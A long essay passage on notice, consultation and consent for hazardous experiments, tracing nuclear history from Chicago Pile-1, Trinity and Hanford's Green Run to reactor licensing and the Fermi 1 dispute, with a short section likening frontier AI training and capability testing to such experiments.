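# Public notice and consent for hazardous experiments, from the first reactors to frontier AI training

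## What notice, consultation and consent mean

On December 2, 1942, physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, started the world's first nuclear reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago. According to UChicago News, nobody had notified the mayor or the city's other elected officials. What do people who run a dangerous experiment owe to those outside the project who share the risk?

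Nuclear engineers, biologists, climate researchers and, most recently, companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems have had to face that question. Governments have responded with licences, public hearings, local review boards, reporting rules and sometimes secrecy. Much of the argument over these responses is confused from the start because people use "informed", "consulted" and "agreed" as if they meant the same thing.

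A hazardous experiment is one whose outcome is uncertain and whose possible harm falls on people who are not taking part. A mountaineer testing a new rope alone is not running one, because nobody else bears the risk. The harm need not be likely. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, counted both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster as risks in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Most of the experiments that have caused public disputes are of the low-probability kind. These disputes are hard to settle partly because the experimenters can usually say, truthfully, that harm is unlikely.

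### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Suppose a laboratory called Fernhill stands at the edge of a market town. Its director plans to alter a cattle virus in June to find out whether the altered virus can spread through the air between pens. A farmer keeps two hundred dairy cows in the next field.

Prior notice means telling someone about an experiment before it begins. If the director writes to the farmer in March, she can move the herd, ask a vet about vaccines, call a newspaper or pay a lawyer to seek a court order, but she cannot refuse the experiment. The letter's usefulness depends on its date and contents. If it reaches her on the last evening of May and mentions "routine virology", there is almost nothing she can do.

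Consultation means asking people for their views without being bound by the answer. The farmer might ask for the work to wait until winter, when her cows are in a barn on the far side of the valley. The director has to listen to her, but can then either agree or start in June anyway.

US guidance on emergency medical research distinguishes unusually carefully between informing people and consulting them. US rules let doctors test treatments on patients who cannot consent, for instance after a cardiac arrest, provided that researchers consult the communities concerned beforehand. In guidance updated in 2013, the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, describes this consultation as a two-way discussion, which an ethics committee must consider before it decides whether the study may go ahead. "Public disclosure" is a one-way transfer of information, which researchers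 must provide both before and after the study. The FDA states that community consultation "is not the same as community consent", but if a community objects strenuously, the committee may decide that the study should not take place there. Poor attendance at a meeting does not prove that the community has no objections.

Consent is agreement that the experimenter must have before going ahead; without it the experiment does not take place. There is a simple way to tell it from the other two, which is to ask what happens if the farmer never replies. After a notice, her silence changes nothing. After a consultation, the director can record that she had her chance. If the director needs her consent, her silence stops the experiment. (Whether a vote or a council could give that consent for the whole town, including residents who said no, is a dispute about what philosophers call collective consent.)

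An incident report means telling someone, after the event, that an experiment went wrong or reached outsiders. Suppose an air filter fails at Fernhill in July. If the director telephones within the hour, the farmer can shut the herd indoors and have the animals tested. If the farmer instead reads about the failure in an annual summary the following spring, she can claim compensation for dead cows and press for better filters. She can't change the decision to run the experiment in either case. An incident report is also possible only if somebody notices the incident. If the filters hold, or if they fail and no one checks, the farmer may never learn that the work took place.

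The Commission's draft articles contain all four duties, though these apply mainly between states. A state that plans to permit a risky activity must send its assessment to the state likely to be affected, then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. The two must consult if either asks. If they fail to agree, the first state may still authorize the activity, so long as it takes the other's interests into account. It must report an emergency without delay. The activity strictly needs permission only from the state where it takes place. A neighbouring country is therefore in roughly the same position as the farmer after a good consultation, with no veto but with technical documents and some time to respond.

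### Who receives the information

The second source of confusion is the recipient. The same letter from Fernhill's director serves a quite different function depending on who it is addressed to.

- A regulator can refuse a licence, attach conditions and send inspectors, and it probably employs someone who can follow the technical file. Secrecy rules may stop its staff from passing that file on.
- A local government can warn the fire brigade and the hospital. In some places it can also forbid the work under its planning or public health powers.
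- Neighbours can take precautions, complain, sue or leave. They know things that the director may not, such as which way the wind blows in June.
- The general public can argue, publish and vote. Few of its members will ever see an entry in an official register, and most of them have little directly at stake.
- A third party whose property may be affected can protect it, insure it or claim for its loss. The dairy farmer is one, but so is a breeder two counties away who buys her calves, and nobody would think of calling that breeder a neighbour.

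The statement "the public was informed" is defensible if the director filed a form with a ministry that keeps a public register, telephoned one town councillor, or posted a letter to every house within a mile. It is also defensible if a press release went out after the filter failed. A later reader cannot tell from the statement whether the farmer had three months' warning or none.

Some drafters try to rule out the weakest readings of these terms. Under the draft articles, states must inform "the public likely to be affected" and find out what those people think. They may withhold data vital to national security or industrial secrets, an exception that could cover a lot. The FDA expects researchers to approach both the community where a study takes place and the community the patients will come from. Notifying elected officials is not enough for the agency, which also counts clergy, local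 activists, tribal leaders and school officials as community representatives. By that standard, a call to the mayor of Chicago about the reactor in 1942 would not have counted as consultation.

### Informed consent in medicine, and where it stops

Consent, the strongest of the four duties, is most clearly established in medicine. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The trial produced *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, a set of ten principles. The first makes the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". The subject must be legally able to consent and free of force, fraud and deceit. Before agreeing, the subject must also learn the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and method, its reasonably expected hazards and its possible effects on health. The researcher who runs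 the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of that consent and cannot delegate the duty. A later principle allows the subject to end the experiment once continuing seems impossible.

In 1974 the US Congress created a national commission on research ethics, which published *The Belmont Report* in 1979. The report derives informed consent from respect for persons, the principle that people capable of deciding for themselves should be allowed to do so. It divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, so a signed form is not enough if the subject cannot understand it. The commission rejected the ordinary medical standard for disclosure, which is whatever doctors in the field usually tell their patients, because research takes place where no common understanding exists. It suggested disclosing what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know, since a volunteer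 takes on risks that no treatment requires.

All of this protects the subject, meaning the person whom researchers enrol. If Fernhill's director had wanted to infect a human volunteer, that volunteer could have refused, asked questions for a week, or withdrawn halfway through. The farmer next door would have had none of those rights. The commission noted that research can harm families and society at large, and it allowed reviewers to weigh such harms, but they could do so without asking the people affected. In a footnote, the commission also declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left that problem to a successor body.

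US rules still do little to protect third parties from the risks of research. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research on human subjects, held a workshop on the problem in 2021, and its agenda, *Review of Third-Party Research Risk*, stated that "there are no regulatory requirements to protect third parties". Seema Shah, a bioethicist quoted in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, was slightly less stark, describing "scattered protections" for certain kinds of bystander. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel 2026) similarly found that US rules set no specific limit on the risks a study may impose on non-participants and do not require their consent.

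The codes require consent from subjects but not from bystanders partly because they were written in response to what doctors had done to people under their control. There is also a moral argument. A researcher uses a subject's body to get the result, and using someone seems to call for permission in a way that exposing a neighbour to a side effect may not. I think the practical reason is the strongest, though. If a patient refuses to join a trial, someone else can take part, but the farmer cannot avoid the air around Fernhill, so her refusal would end the experiment for everyone if her consent were required. Steel argues that nearly every study has some effect on outsiders, if only on parking near the clinic, so a rule of individual consent would let any one of thousands of people halt almost any research at any time. Researchers could not even list everyone they would need to ask.

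That is a good argument against giving each neighbour a veto, but it does not weaken the case for telling them about the experiment. One alternative that Steel describes comes from a report on proposed trials that would have infected volunteers with the Zika virus. It would allow risks to bystanders only if researchers could bring them close to zero, because bystanders generally cannot know about the risks, guard against them or agree to them. With prior notice, bystanders would know about the risks and could better guard against them.

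### Training runs and capability tests

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, which a computer combines with a user's words to produce a reply. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that sets those numbers. Engineers start with random values and feed in vast amounts of text, and the model predicts each next fragment. After every batch of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, and several laws impose duties when it passes a threshold. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and producing one typically takes many thousands of specialized chips.

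Engineers then refine the model for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. For example, they may have it write and run code, and reward the attempts that work. Developers increasingly look to this stage for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review. The whole training process counts as an experiment because its outcome is partly unknown. Engineers can often forecast how well a model will predict text, but they have to test it to learn what it can do with that skill.

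Some of those tests, called dangerous-capability tests, check whether a model could cause serious harm. Evaluators might ask it to break into a dummy company's computer network, or to solve problems that someone making a biological weapon would face. They often switch off the safeguards that make a public chatbot refuse such requests, to learn the most the model could do, including if someone stole it and removed the safeguards. To contain the test, they run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from everything else.

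The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) groups safeguards under training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. For questions of notice, it helps to treat testing and internal use as separate stages too, because both can happen before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

During the first part of training, when the model learns to guess text, it only does arithmetic, and the main danger to outsiders is that someone steals the model file. The danger grows in post-training if the model can run programs and its environment has a working internet connection. Testing adds a deliberate attempt to draw out harmful behaviour, which training usually lacks. If the sandbox leaks, an attack meant for a dummy network can hit a real one. The owner of that network is then in the dairy farmer's position, but may be on another continent, where letters to every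 house within a mile of the experiment would not reach them.

Internal use begins when the company's staff start using the model for work such as writing software or running research, perhaps months before any customer sees it. Its mistakes can then affect any accounts and systems the staff have connected to it. Release exposes the most people to the model's errors and to users who mean harm. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose file it has published.

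In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Linnet Taylor argues that releasing an AI model is an experiment on society, conducted without the institutional checks that followed Nuremberg and Belmont. Taylor's examples include lawyers who filed AI-drafted briefs citing cases that did not exist. The argument is persuasive about the scale of the experiment and about how seldom people notice that they are part of it. It applies less well before release, when the people at risk are not using the model and may not know it exists.

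## Secret reactors, bomb tests and releases, 1942 to 1953

### Chicago Pile-1

The Chicago physicists had planned to build their reactor outside the city, in the Argonne Forest about 25 miles to the southwest, where Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's work at the university, had found a site. According to the University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, construction workers there went on strike in late October 1942, and it soon became clear that the site would not be ready until the end of the year. The Chicago Maroon, the student newspaper, later explained that the contractor had been using non-union labour. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, then told Compton that he could run it safely on campus.

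Fermi based his confidence on a calculation of how fast the power would rise. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Power grows if each generation of neutrons is larger than the last, and in a graphite reactor a generation lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. If every neutron came out at once, even a slight increase per generation would make the power climb too fast for anyone to react. However, the fragments of split nuclei emit less than 1 percent of the neutrons seconds or even a minute later. As long as the increase per generation is smaller than that share, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so they limit how fast the power rises. Compton checked the figures and wrote that the power should take "some minutes" to double. That left time to push in control rods coated with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. The pile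 had three sets of rods, one of them automatic, according to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*.

Compton told Fermi to go ahead without informing Robert Maynard Hutchins, the university's president. Hutchins was a former law school dean who, Compton wrote, "was in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved". Compton admitted that protocol required him to ask, but he believed that Hutchins would have had to say no for the university's sake, and that "this answer would have been wrong". UChicago News says it is debated whether Hutchins knew anyway. Robert Rosner, a Chicago professor interviewed for WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project's Work In Chicago?*, thinks that Hutchins "might have had some vague notion".

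Compton did not tell his own superiors either. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, learned in November that the pile was being built at Stagg Field, as did the S-1 Executive Committee, the scientists who oversaw atomic research for the government. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes their alarm at the possibility of an uncontrolled chain reaction in a crowded city. Groves and a group of scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, took several days to conclude that there was little danger. Groves and the committee already knew the project's secrets, so withholding the location from them did not help keep the work secret from Germany.

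The pile worked on December 2, at half a watt. Rosner says that in hindsight the public was in no danger, but that the scientists "were probably taking a chance". Historians at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme after the war, were harsher. The Maroon quotes them describing a "gamble with a possibly catastrophic experiment". Both judgements can be right, because the good result does not show how sure anyone could have been beforehand.

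Compton's best defence is that he believed Germany was ahead, but waiting for the Argonne buildings would probably have delayed the experiment by weeks rather than years. The largest decision that depended on the experiment was made before its result was known. According to Atomic Archive, Groves instructed DuPont, the chemical company that would build the plutonium plants, to start design and construction on December 1, the day before the pile ran.

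### Who judged the risk of igniting the atmosphere

Some of the same physicists had already considered a danger to everyone on Earth. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, another theorist on the project, recalled in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* that Oppenheimer was alarmed and took the problem to Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". According to Science Musings (1992), Compton later wrote that accepting Nazi slavery would have been better than risking the end of mankind.

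Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin then studied the problem in more detail. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of very hot air with the energy the patch would lose. Hot electrons give off x-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", and the fire could sustain itself only if that ratio fell below one. According to Physics Today, they found that losses always exceeded gains, though by a smaller margin at very high temperatures.

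Their written report, dated 1946, concluded that no self-propagating reaction was likely "whatever the temperature" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). It also acknowledged an "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and recommended further work (Nuclear Secrecy Blog). The report stayed classified until 1973 (Nautilus, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*).

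Everyone known to have judged the risk of the atmosphere catching fire worked on the bomb. They had every reason to get the answer right, since they would have died with everyone else, and they did. But they also most wanted the work to continue, and nobody outside the project could check their assumptions. Bethe recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Fermi jokingly took bets just before the first test on whether the atmosphere would ignite.

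### Trinity

That test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Oppenheimer thought the plutonium bomb too complex to use untried, and a dud dropped in combat would have given the enemy its plutonium. The nearest home outside the range was only twenty miles away, according to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history. Groves feared legal liability, so Army intelligence agents tried to map everyone living within forty miles, but they missed several ranch families.

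Weeks earlier, two scientists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, had warned that radioactive dust might force the Army to evacuate nearby towns. According to the National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified government records, a doctor at the laboratory named James Nolan brought Groves a safety plan. An evacuation would attract reporters, and Groves asked Nolan whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to a chain of sensational newspapers. Groves approved the plan only after Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, intervened.

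Under the plan, 140 enlisted men waited near the settlement of Bingham with vehicles, tents and enough supplies for 450 people for two days. Oppenheimer had agreed that they should move residents whose total radiation exposure was in the range of 60 to 100 roentgens. The lower figure was 600 times the official daily limit of 0.1 roentgen.

The Army also had explanations ready. William Laurence, a newspaper reporter working for the project, helped draft four press releases, including one with death notices, according to Business Insider. The Army used the mildest. In the text, preserved in Trinity Remembered's *Official Statement*, it blamed the blast on an ammunition magazine and reported no injuries, but added that gas shells might make it desirable to evacuate "a few civilians from their homes". Newspapers had little other information. AP's *Munitions Explode at Alamo Dump* repeated the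 Army's account, along with reports that people in Gallup, 235 miles away, had noticed the explosion.

The neighbours received no prior notice and were then given a false report of the incident. A rancher who believed the report had no reason to bring in the cattle or distrust the drinking water.

Arthur Breslow, who was measuring fallout, drove through a valley covered in sand-like dust, breathing through a slice of bread because he had forgotten his respirator. When he reached a radio, he heard that the radiation count was rising and that an evacuation might be imminent. The readings then fell, and the soldiers went home that afternoon. Warren wrote privately to Nolan, "Boy what a narrow escape", adding that a steady wind would have meant "high mortality". He advised Groves to hold any later test at least 150 miles from where anyone lived.

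The people the Army had missed included the Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson near a canyon where readings were very high. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's medical director, estimated that they had received 47 roentgens in two weeks, compared with an allowable 1.4. Rain on the night after the test had carried some of the fallout into their drinking water. Hempelmann and his colleagues visited several times, took samples and asked after the family's health, but apparently never mentioned a risk, even in November 1945, three months after the bomb had become public knowledge. Years later Hempelmann said of those who had probably been overexposed that "we just assumed we got away with it."

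A 2010 study for the Centers for Disease Control found that exposure rates in some public areas after the test had reached 10,000 times the level now allowed, but too little was known about the radioactive material people had taken into their bodies to judge the effect on their health. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that the fallout caused 9.7 percent of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 percent of all their cancers. It expected five counties to account for more than 70 percent of the excess cases. The institute's estimates come from models because doctors cannot tell which tumours the test caused.

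In 1990, Congress created a compensation scheme for people exposed to nuclear tests, but it left out New Mexico's residents. The National Security Archive cites a finding that 28 of the state's 33 counties had received more fallout than some counties the scheme already covered. Congress extended the scheme to New Mexico in 2025, eighty years after the Trinity test.

### The Green Run

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for American bombs. Its workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and radioactive iodine-131 escaped up the chimney. The body concentrates iodine in the thyroid gland, where the radiation can cause cancer. Half of the iodine-131 decays every eight days, so by 1949 the plant commonly let fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it. Filters called scrubbers removed about 90 percent of the remaining iodine.

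On December 3, 1949, Hanford staff deliberately dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers off, and released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air. The iodine in the fuel halved every eight days, so cooling it for 90 days would have left about one six-hundredth as much. The fullest public history of this Green Run comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a presidential panel that reported in 1995. According to the committee, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant released 15 curies of the same isotope. Hanford's routine operations released far more than the Green Run in total, nearly 685,000 curies between 1944 and 1947.

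The purpose was to help the US Air Force learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants, and estimate their output, from the gases they gave off. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb. In earlier trials the Air Force's instruments had detected nothing beyond two miles from Hanford, because the plant had cut its emissions so much. In October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran the site, agreed to release a larger cloud.

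The plan called for weather that would keep the cloud off the ground until it had thinned out. The weather turned out differently, but Jack Healy, a radiation safety specialist at Hanford, decided to go ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The cloud hung over the area for several days, and some readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level then permitted for continuous exposure. Contaminated instruments spoiled many of the measurements, but aircraft detected the gases more than 100 miles away.

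ACHRE estimated that the release would cause 0.04 fatal cancers among the 30,000 people exposed, or about a one in twenty-five chance that it killed anybody. The planners could not have known this, because nobody at Hanford yet understood that most of the dose, especially for children, would come from the milk of cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" that month, but warned that his safety staff would resist a repeat. Healy thought Parker would have objected strongly beforehand if he had known about the milk.

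It is also unclear what the Air Force gained from the Green Run. ACHRE found no reference to it in the classified histories of the service's atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on detecting plutonium plants mentioned it only in a list of uses of a particular instrument.

People living downwind learned of the release in 1986. That February the Department of Energy gave activists 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years, and reporters and local residents found the release named in them, as ACHRE recounts. In 1993 Congress's auditors reported twelve more secret releases. Further searches by government departments brought the total to several hundred releases between 1944 and the 1960s.

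### Secrets kept from the enemy and secrets kept from the neighbours

ACHRE pointed out that an official can hide the existence of a risk, the purpose behind it or the technical means, and that a good reason for hiding one of these may not justify hiding the others. During the later atmospheric bomb tests, for example, the government kept the designs secret but often told the public that a hazardous activity was under way.

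It would have been very hard to separate them in Chicago. News that a pile of graphite and uranium could sustain a chain reaction might have helped German physicists, and even a vague warning to the neighbourhood would have invited questions. WBEZ reports that the Army was still guarding the secret in the spring of 1945, when officers seized every copy of an issue of the Maroon because half a sentence mentioned Compton's research on atomic energy. The case for not telling the public was strong, but it did not extend to Hutchins, whom Compton could have sworn to secrecy. By his account, Compton didn't tell Hutchins because he expected him to refuse.

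At Trinity the Army could have warned people without revealing the bomb. It already had a false story about gas shells to justify an evacuation, and it could have used a similar one the day before the test to keep families and animals indoors. This would have been poor notice, because people would have been misled about the purpose, but it would have given them a chance to protect themselves. Groves also put secrecy first at Hanford. When DuPont proposed a practice evacuation of the construction camp during the war, he refused, saying it would destroy the project's security.

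After the war, officials increasingly gave public opinion as a reason for secrecy. In 1946 two security agents took a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, around nearby farms, where he posed as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture". When the owners weren't looking, he held a radiation detector to their animals' throats. Herde later wrote that revealing a regional iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact", though he also mentioned a possible defence reason.

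The Army's radiological weapons programme left the clearest record. In sixty-five tests between 1949 and 1952, it scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. A memorandum prepared for President Truman called the risk "negligible" but warned of "an adverse public reaction" if people learned of the tests prematurely. Joseph Hamilton, a scientist who supported the programme and chaired its safety panel, worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would stumble on the site. He proposed a public announcement, but officials rejected the idea. ACHRE found no explicit written argument that revealing the programme's general outline would harm national security.

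Officials who thought a project vital could reasonably fear that the public would refuse it. In 1958, Teller chose a site in Alaska for a harbour to be dug with nuclear explosions. The proposal was public, and popular opposition ended it within four years. But the risk of refusal is a reason to make the case to the people concerned, or to somebody who can judge it for them. It is not a military reason for secrecy.

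Safety precautions for secret tests also tended to protect the people who already knew about them. From 1944 to 1961 the Los Alamos laboratory tested bomb components in a canyon about three miles from the town, setting off 244 explosions with radioactive lanthanum. After a safety study in 1949 and 1950, it fired only when the wind blew away from the town and the laboratory. Several Pueblo Indian and Spanish-speaking communities lived within twelve miles, with the nearest pueblo about eight miles downwind. Their exposures remained lower than those in Los Alamos, according to ACHRE, but the laboratory made no concerted effort to tell the Pueblo people about the tests until 1994.

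The wartime justification was that the country was in a race in which a few weeks might matter, and that officials could expect to explain everything once the war was over. Neither applied to the Green Run. By then, the AEC's own safety advisers had concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". There is no sign that a deadline prevented Healy from waiting for better weather, and the release stayed secret for 36 years. The Soviet threat was real, and ACHRE accepted that the government needed to hide the purpose of the release, since the Soviet Union might otherwise have learned to conceal its plants. ACHRE did not feel able to judge whether the government could have warned the public of the release without revealing its purpose.

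Such a warning would have had limits, since in 1949 it would probably have advised people to close their windows without mentioning milk. An incident report would have been of little use unless it arrived within days, because the iodine was decaying quickly. By 1986, people could only learn from it what had been done to them.

### What the 1995 committee proposed

ACHRE concluded that the health risks from these releases appeared negligible in retrospect, but that the secrecy had done lasting damage. People had received no warning, lost their peace of mind and stopped trusting the government. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's view that the secrecy had probably done more harm than the radiation. Tom Bailie, a farmer near Hanford, told the committee of a "death mile" where every family had thyroid disease, cancer or handicapped children.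 The committee doubted that, after decades of concealment, any federally funded study, however good, could reassure him that the releases had not caused those illnesses.

The committee answered "a qualified yes" to the question of whether the government could carry out another Green Run. By then, environmental law normally required public review, but agencies could keep all or part of an assessment secret on national security grounds.

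ACHRE proposed that where secrecy rules out public notice, an independent panel should have to approve any release of a hazardous substance. The panel would consist of citizen representatives and experts from outside government, all with security clearances. It would check that the release was necessary and its risks as small as possible, and make sure that officials kept records so that they could account to the public at the earliest safe date.

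This would have given a few outsiders a veto on behalf of people who could not know they needed one. A veto goes further than prior notice, but the families downwind would still have had no warning to shut their windows. Much would have depended on who sat on the panel. The Dugway safety panel had raised serious concerns about radioactive dust, and ACHRE judged that it had behaved responsibly on the whole, but its chairman, Hamilton, was greatly disappointed when the Army cancelled the programme.

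Existing oversight was limited. *Environmental Oversight of Classified Federal Research* (Steinhardt, 1996), testimony to the Senate on behalf of Congress's auditors, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) saw perhaps two or three wholly or partly classified impact statements a year. Two staff members reviewed them, and the agency kept no record of them. The EPA officials responsible for reviewing statements from the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency did not know whom to contact at those agencies. The testimony also describes the government's recent transfer of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Tennessee. Officials assessed the environmental risks in secret and told the public once the uranium had arrived.

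The government rejected the independent panel in 1997. The Human Radiation Interagency Working Group's *Protecting Future Human Subjects* argued that secret releases were extremely rare, that the panel could hardly match the EPA's enforcement powers, and that it would add bureaucracy without necessarily making anyone safer. Instead, the EPA would get better access to classified programmes, keep a permanent file of its secret reviews and give Congress information on request. The enforcement argument has some force, since a panel that meets once in several years cannot carry out inspections. But ACHRE had wanted the panel for its independence, and the government's plan did not require any citizen representative to approve a secret release in advance.

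## Reactor licensing and the neighbours, 1950 to 2026

### Distance in place of consent

Once the United States planned to sell electricity from reactors, it could not hide them as the Army had hidden Chicago Pile-1. It could still avoid having to ask the neighbours by making sure that there were none. In the late 1940s the AEC's Reactor Safeguard Committee, a panel of outside scientists, worked out how much empty land each reactor needed around it. Many accounts date the formula to 1950, but Mazuzan, in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation written with J. Samuel Walker, says the committee had developed it by 1948:

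radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, roughly three times the electricity it delivers. The committee assumed a reactor with no sealed building around it and an accident in which half of the radioactive fission products drifted away in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and for the time needed to evacuate. Even so, a person at the boundary would have received 300 roentgens, enough to kill some people. That dose is three times the top of the range at which the Army had planned to evacuate people near the Trinity test.

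For a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, the square root is 500 and the radius is 5 miles. For one of 3,000,000 kilowatts, the square root is about 1,732 and the radius is just over 17 miles. The area inside the circle is proportional to the power, so it grows from about 79 square miles to about 940, nearly the size of Rhode Island. The larger reactor would supply about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and utilities were ordering reactors of that size by the late 1960s. No utility could have bought and emptied that much land close to the cities it served.

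Outside the exclusion area, the committee described a second "hazard area" where people could live but there should be no large towns or important industries. Without involving the residents, it judged the remaining danger there "tolerable for any individual resident".

Engineers soon offered containment as a substitute for distance. General Electric enclosed a test reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell because Schenectady, Troy and Albany were only 25 to 30 miles away. In 1956 Willard Libby, one of the AEC's five commissioners, told a senator that power reactors would come to rely more on containment than on isolation. He added that there was no such thing as an "absolutely safe nuclear reactor".

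The AEC had no formula to replace the old one, so it judged each site separately. In 1958 its advisers accepted a small plant at Elk River, Minnesota, on conditions that included a tightly sealed containment and more land. The company had estimated that in the worst credible accident, someone who stayed at the boundary for eight hours would receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. Later that year Clifford Beck, who ran the AEC's hazards branch, said that anything over 200 rems would concern him. In 1959 the AEC proposed minimum exclusion distances of a quarter to three-quarters of a mile. Utilities objected even to these distances, and one executive warned that the figures would "tend to become fixed in the public mind".

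### Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie. The site was about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Under the old formula, a plant producing 300 megawatts of heat would have needed an empty circle five and a half miles in radius, or about 94 square miles, while the company's tract covered about 1.4 square miles.

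The design, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder. Most power reactors use water to slow their neutrons, but a fast breeder leaves them fast and uses the spare ones to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, so it can make at least as much fuel as it burns. Liquid sodium carries away the heat, but the sodium can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

The advisers worried most about what would happen as the fuel heated up. Rising temperature slows the chain reaction in a stable reactor, but it had sped the reaction up in some experiments on a small government breeder in Idaho. During one such test in November 1955, an operator used a slow shutdown method when the chief scientist wanted a fast one. The whole incident took about two seconds, and part of the core had already melted when the scientist hit the fast control.

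On June 6, 1956, the AEC's safety advisers, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote to the agency's general manager that they knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without danger to the public, and they doubted that the necessary experiments would be finished before the company wanted to start it up. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee, explained in a later letter that he wanted experience with a prototype because new technologies produce surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail".

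The AEC did not publish the committee's letter. Harold Price, who ran its licensing division, gave the applicant a copy in mid-June. Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with the chairman, Lewis Strauss, read the letter's conclusions to a congressional subcommittee at the end of the month. When Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, demanded the full text, the AEC sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential". Anderson's staff sent it back. The governor of Michigan, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for a copy, but the AEC refused, even though the applicant had one and his state would have to deal with an accident.

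Officials had reasons for keeping such letters private. Price thought advisers would be less candid in public and outsiders would mistake one stage in a long negotiation for a verdict. These concerns are reasonable, but they do not explain why the company could read the letter and the governor could not. The commissioners seem not to have realised in July that the company had it. When they learned this in October, they released the letter and told Congress that asking for confidentiality had been "a mistake".

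By then the AEC had granted the construction permit. The commissioners approved it on August 1 by three votes to one, with Murray dissenting, on condition that the company solve the safety problems before operating the plant. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety, but he thought the chances of solving the problems were good and that waiting might delay an important programme. In June, before the AEC had decided whether to allow the plant, Strauss had told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8.

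The AEC's rules allowed it to announce a proposed permit and wait fifteen days for objections, hold a hearing first, or issue the permit and give people thirty days to object. It chose the third option, as it had for its two earlier power reactors. Residents had notice years before the reactor would operate, but the agency officially invited objections only after it had approved the permit.

### The unions' challenge

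On August 31 three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked for a hearing and a halt to construction. They claimed the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a law review note on the case. They also had political reasons. Organized labour wanted the government to build power reactors itself, 1956 was an election year, and Democrats in Congress had encouraged the unions to act. Mazuzan notes that Governor Williams had by then accepted his own advisers' view that the permit's conditions were adequate.

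The AEC granted the hearing but refused to stop construction. The hearing opened in Washington on January 8, 1957, and lasted, with breaks, until August. It was the first time the public could hear leading experts argue about the safety of a particular reactor. Seventeen witnesses testified, and the transcript ran to 3,919 pages. Benjamin Sigal, the unions' lead lawyer, questioned members of the safety committee under oath. The four he asked about the 1956 letter all stood by it, though they said research had since made progress. Hans Bethe, by then a consultant to the company, explained how engineers could look for instability at low power before it became dangerous.

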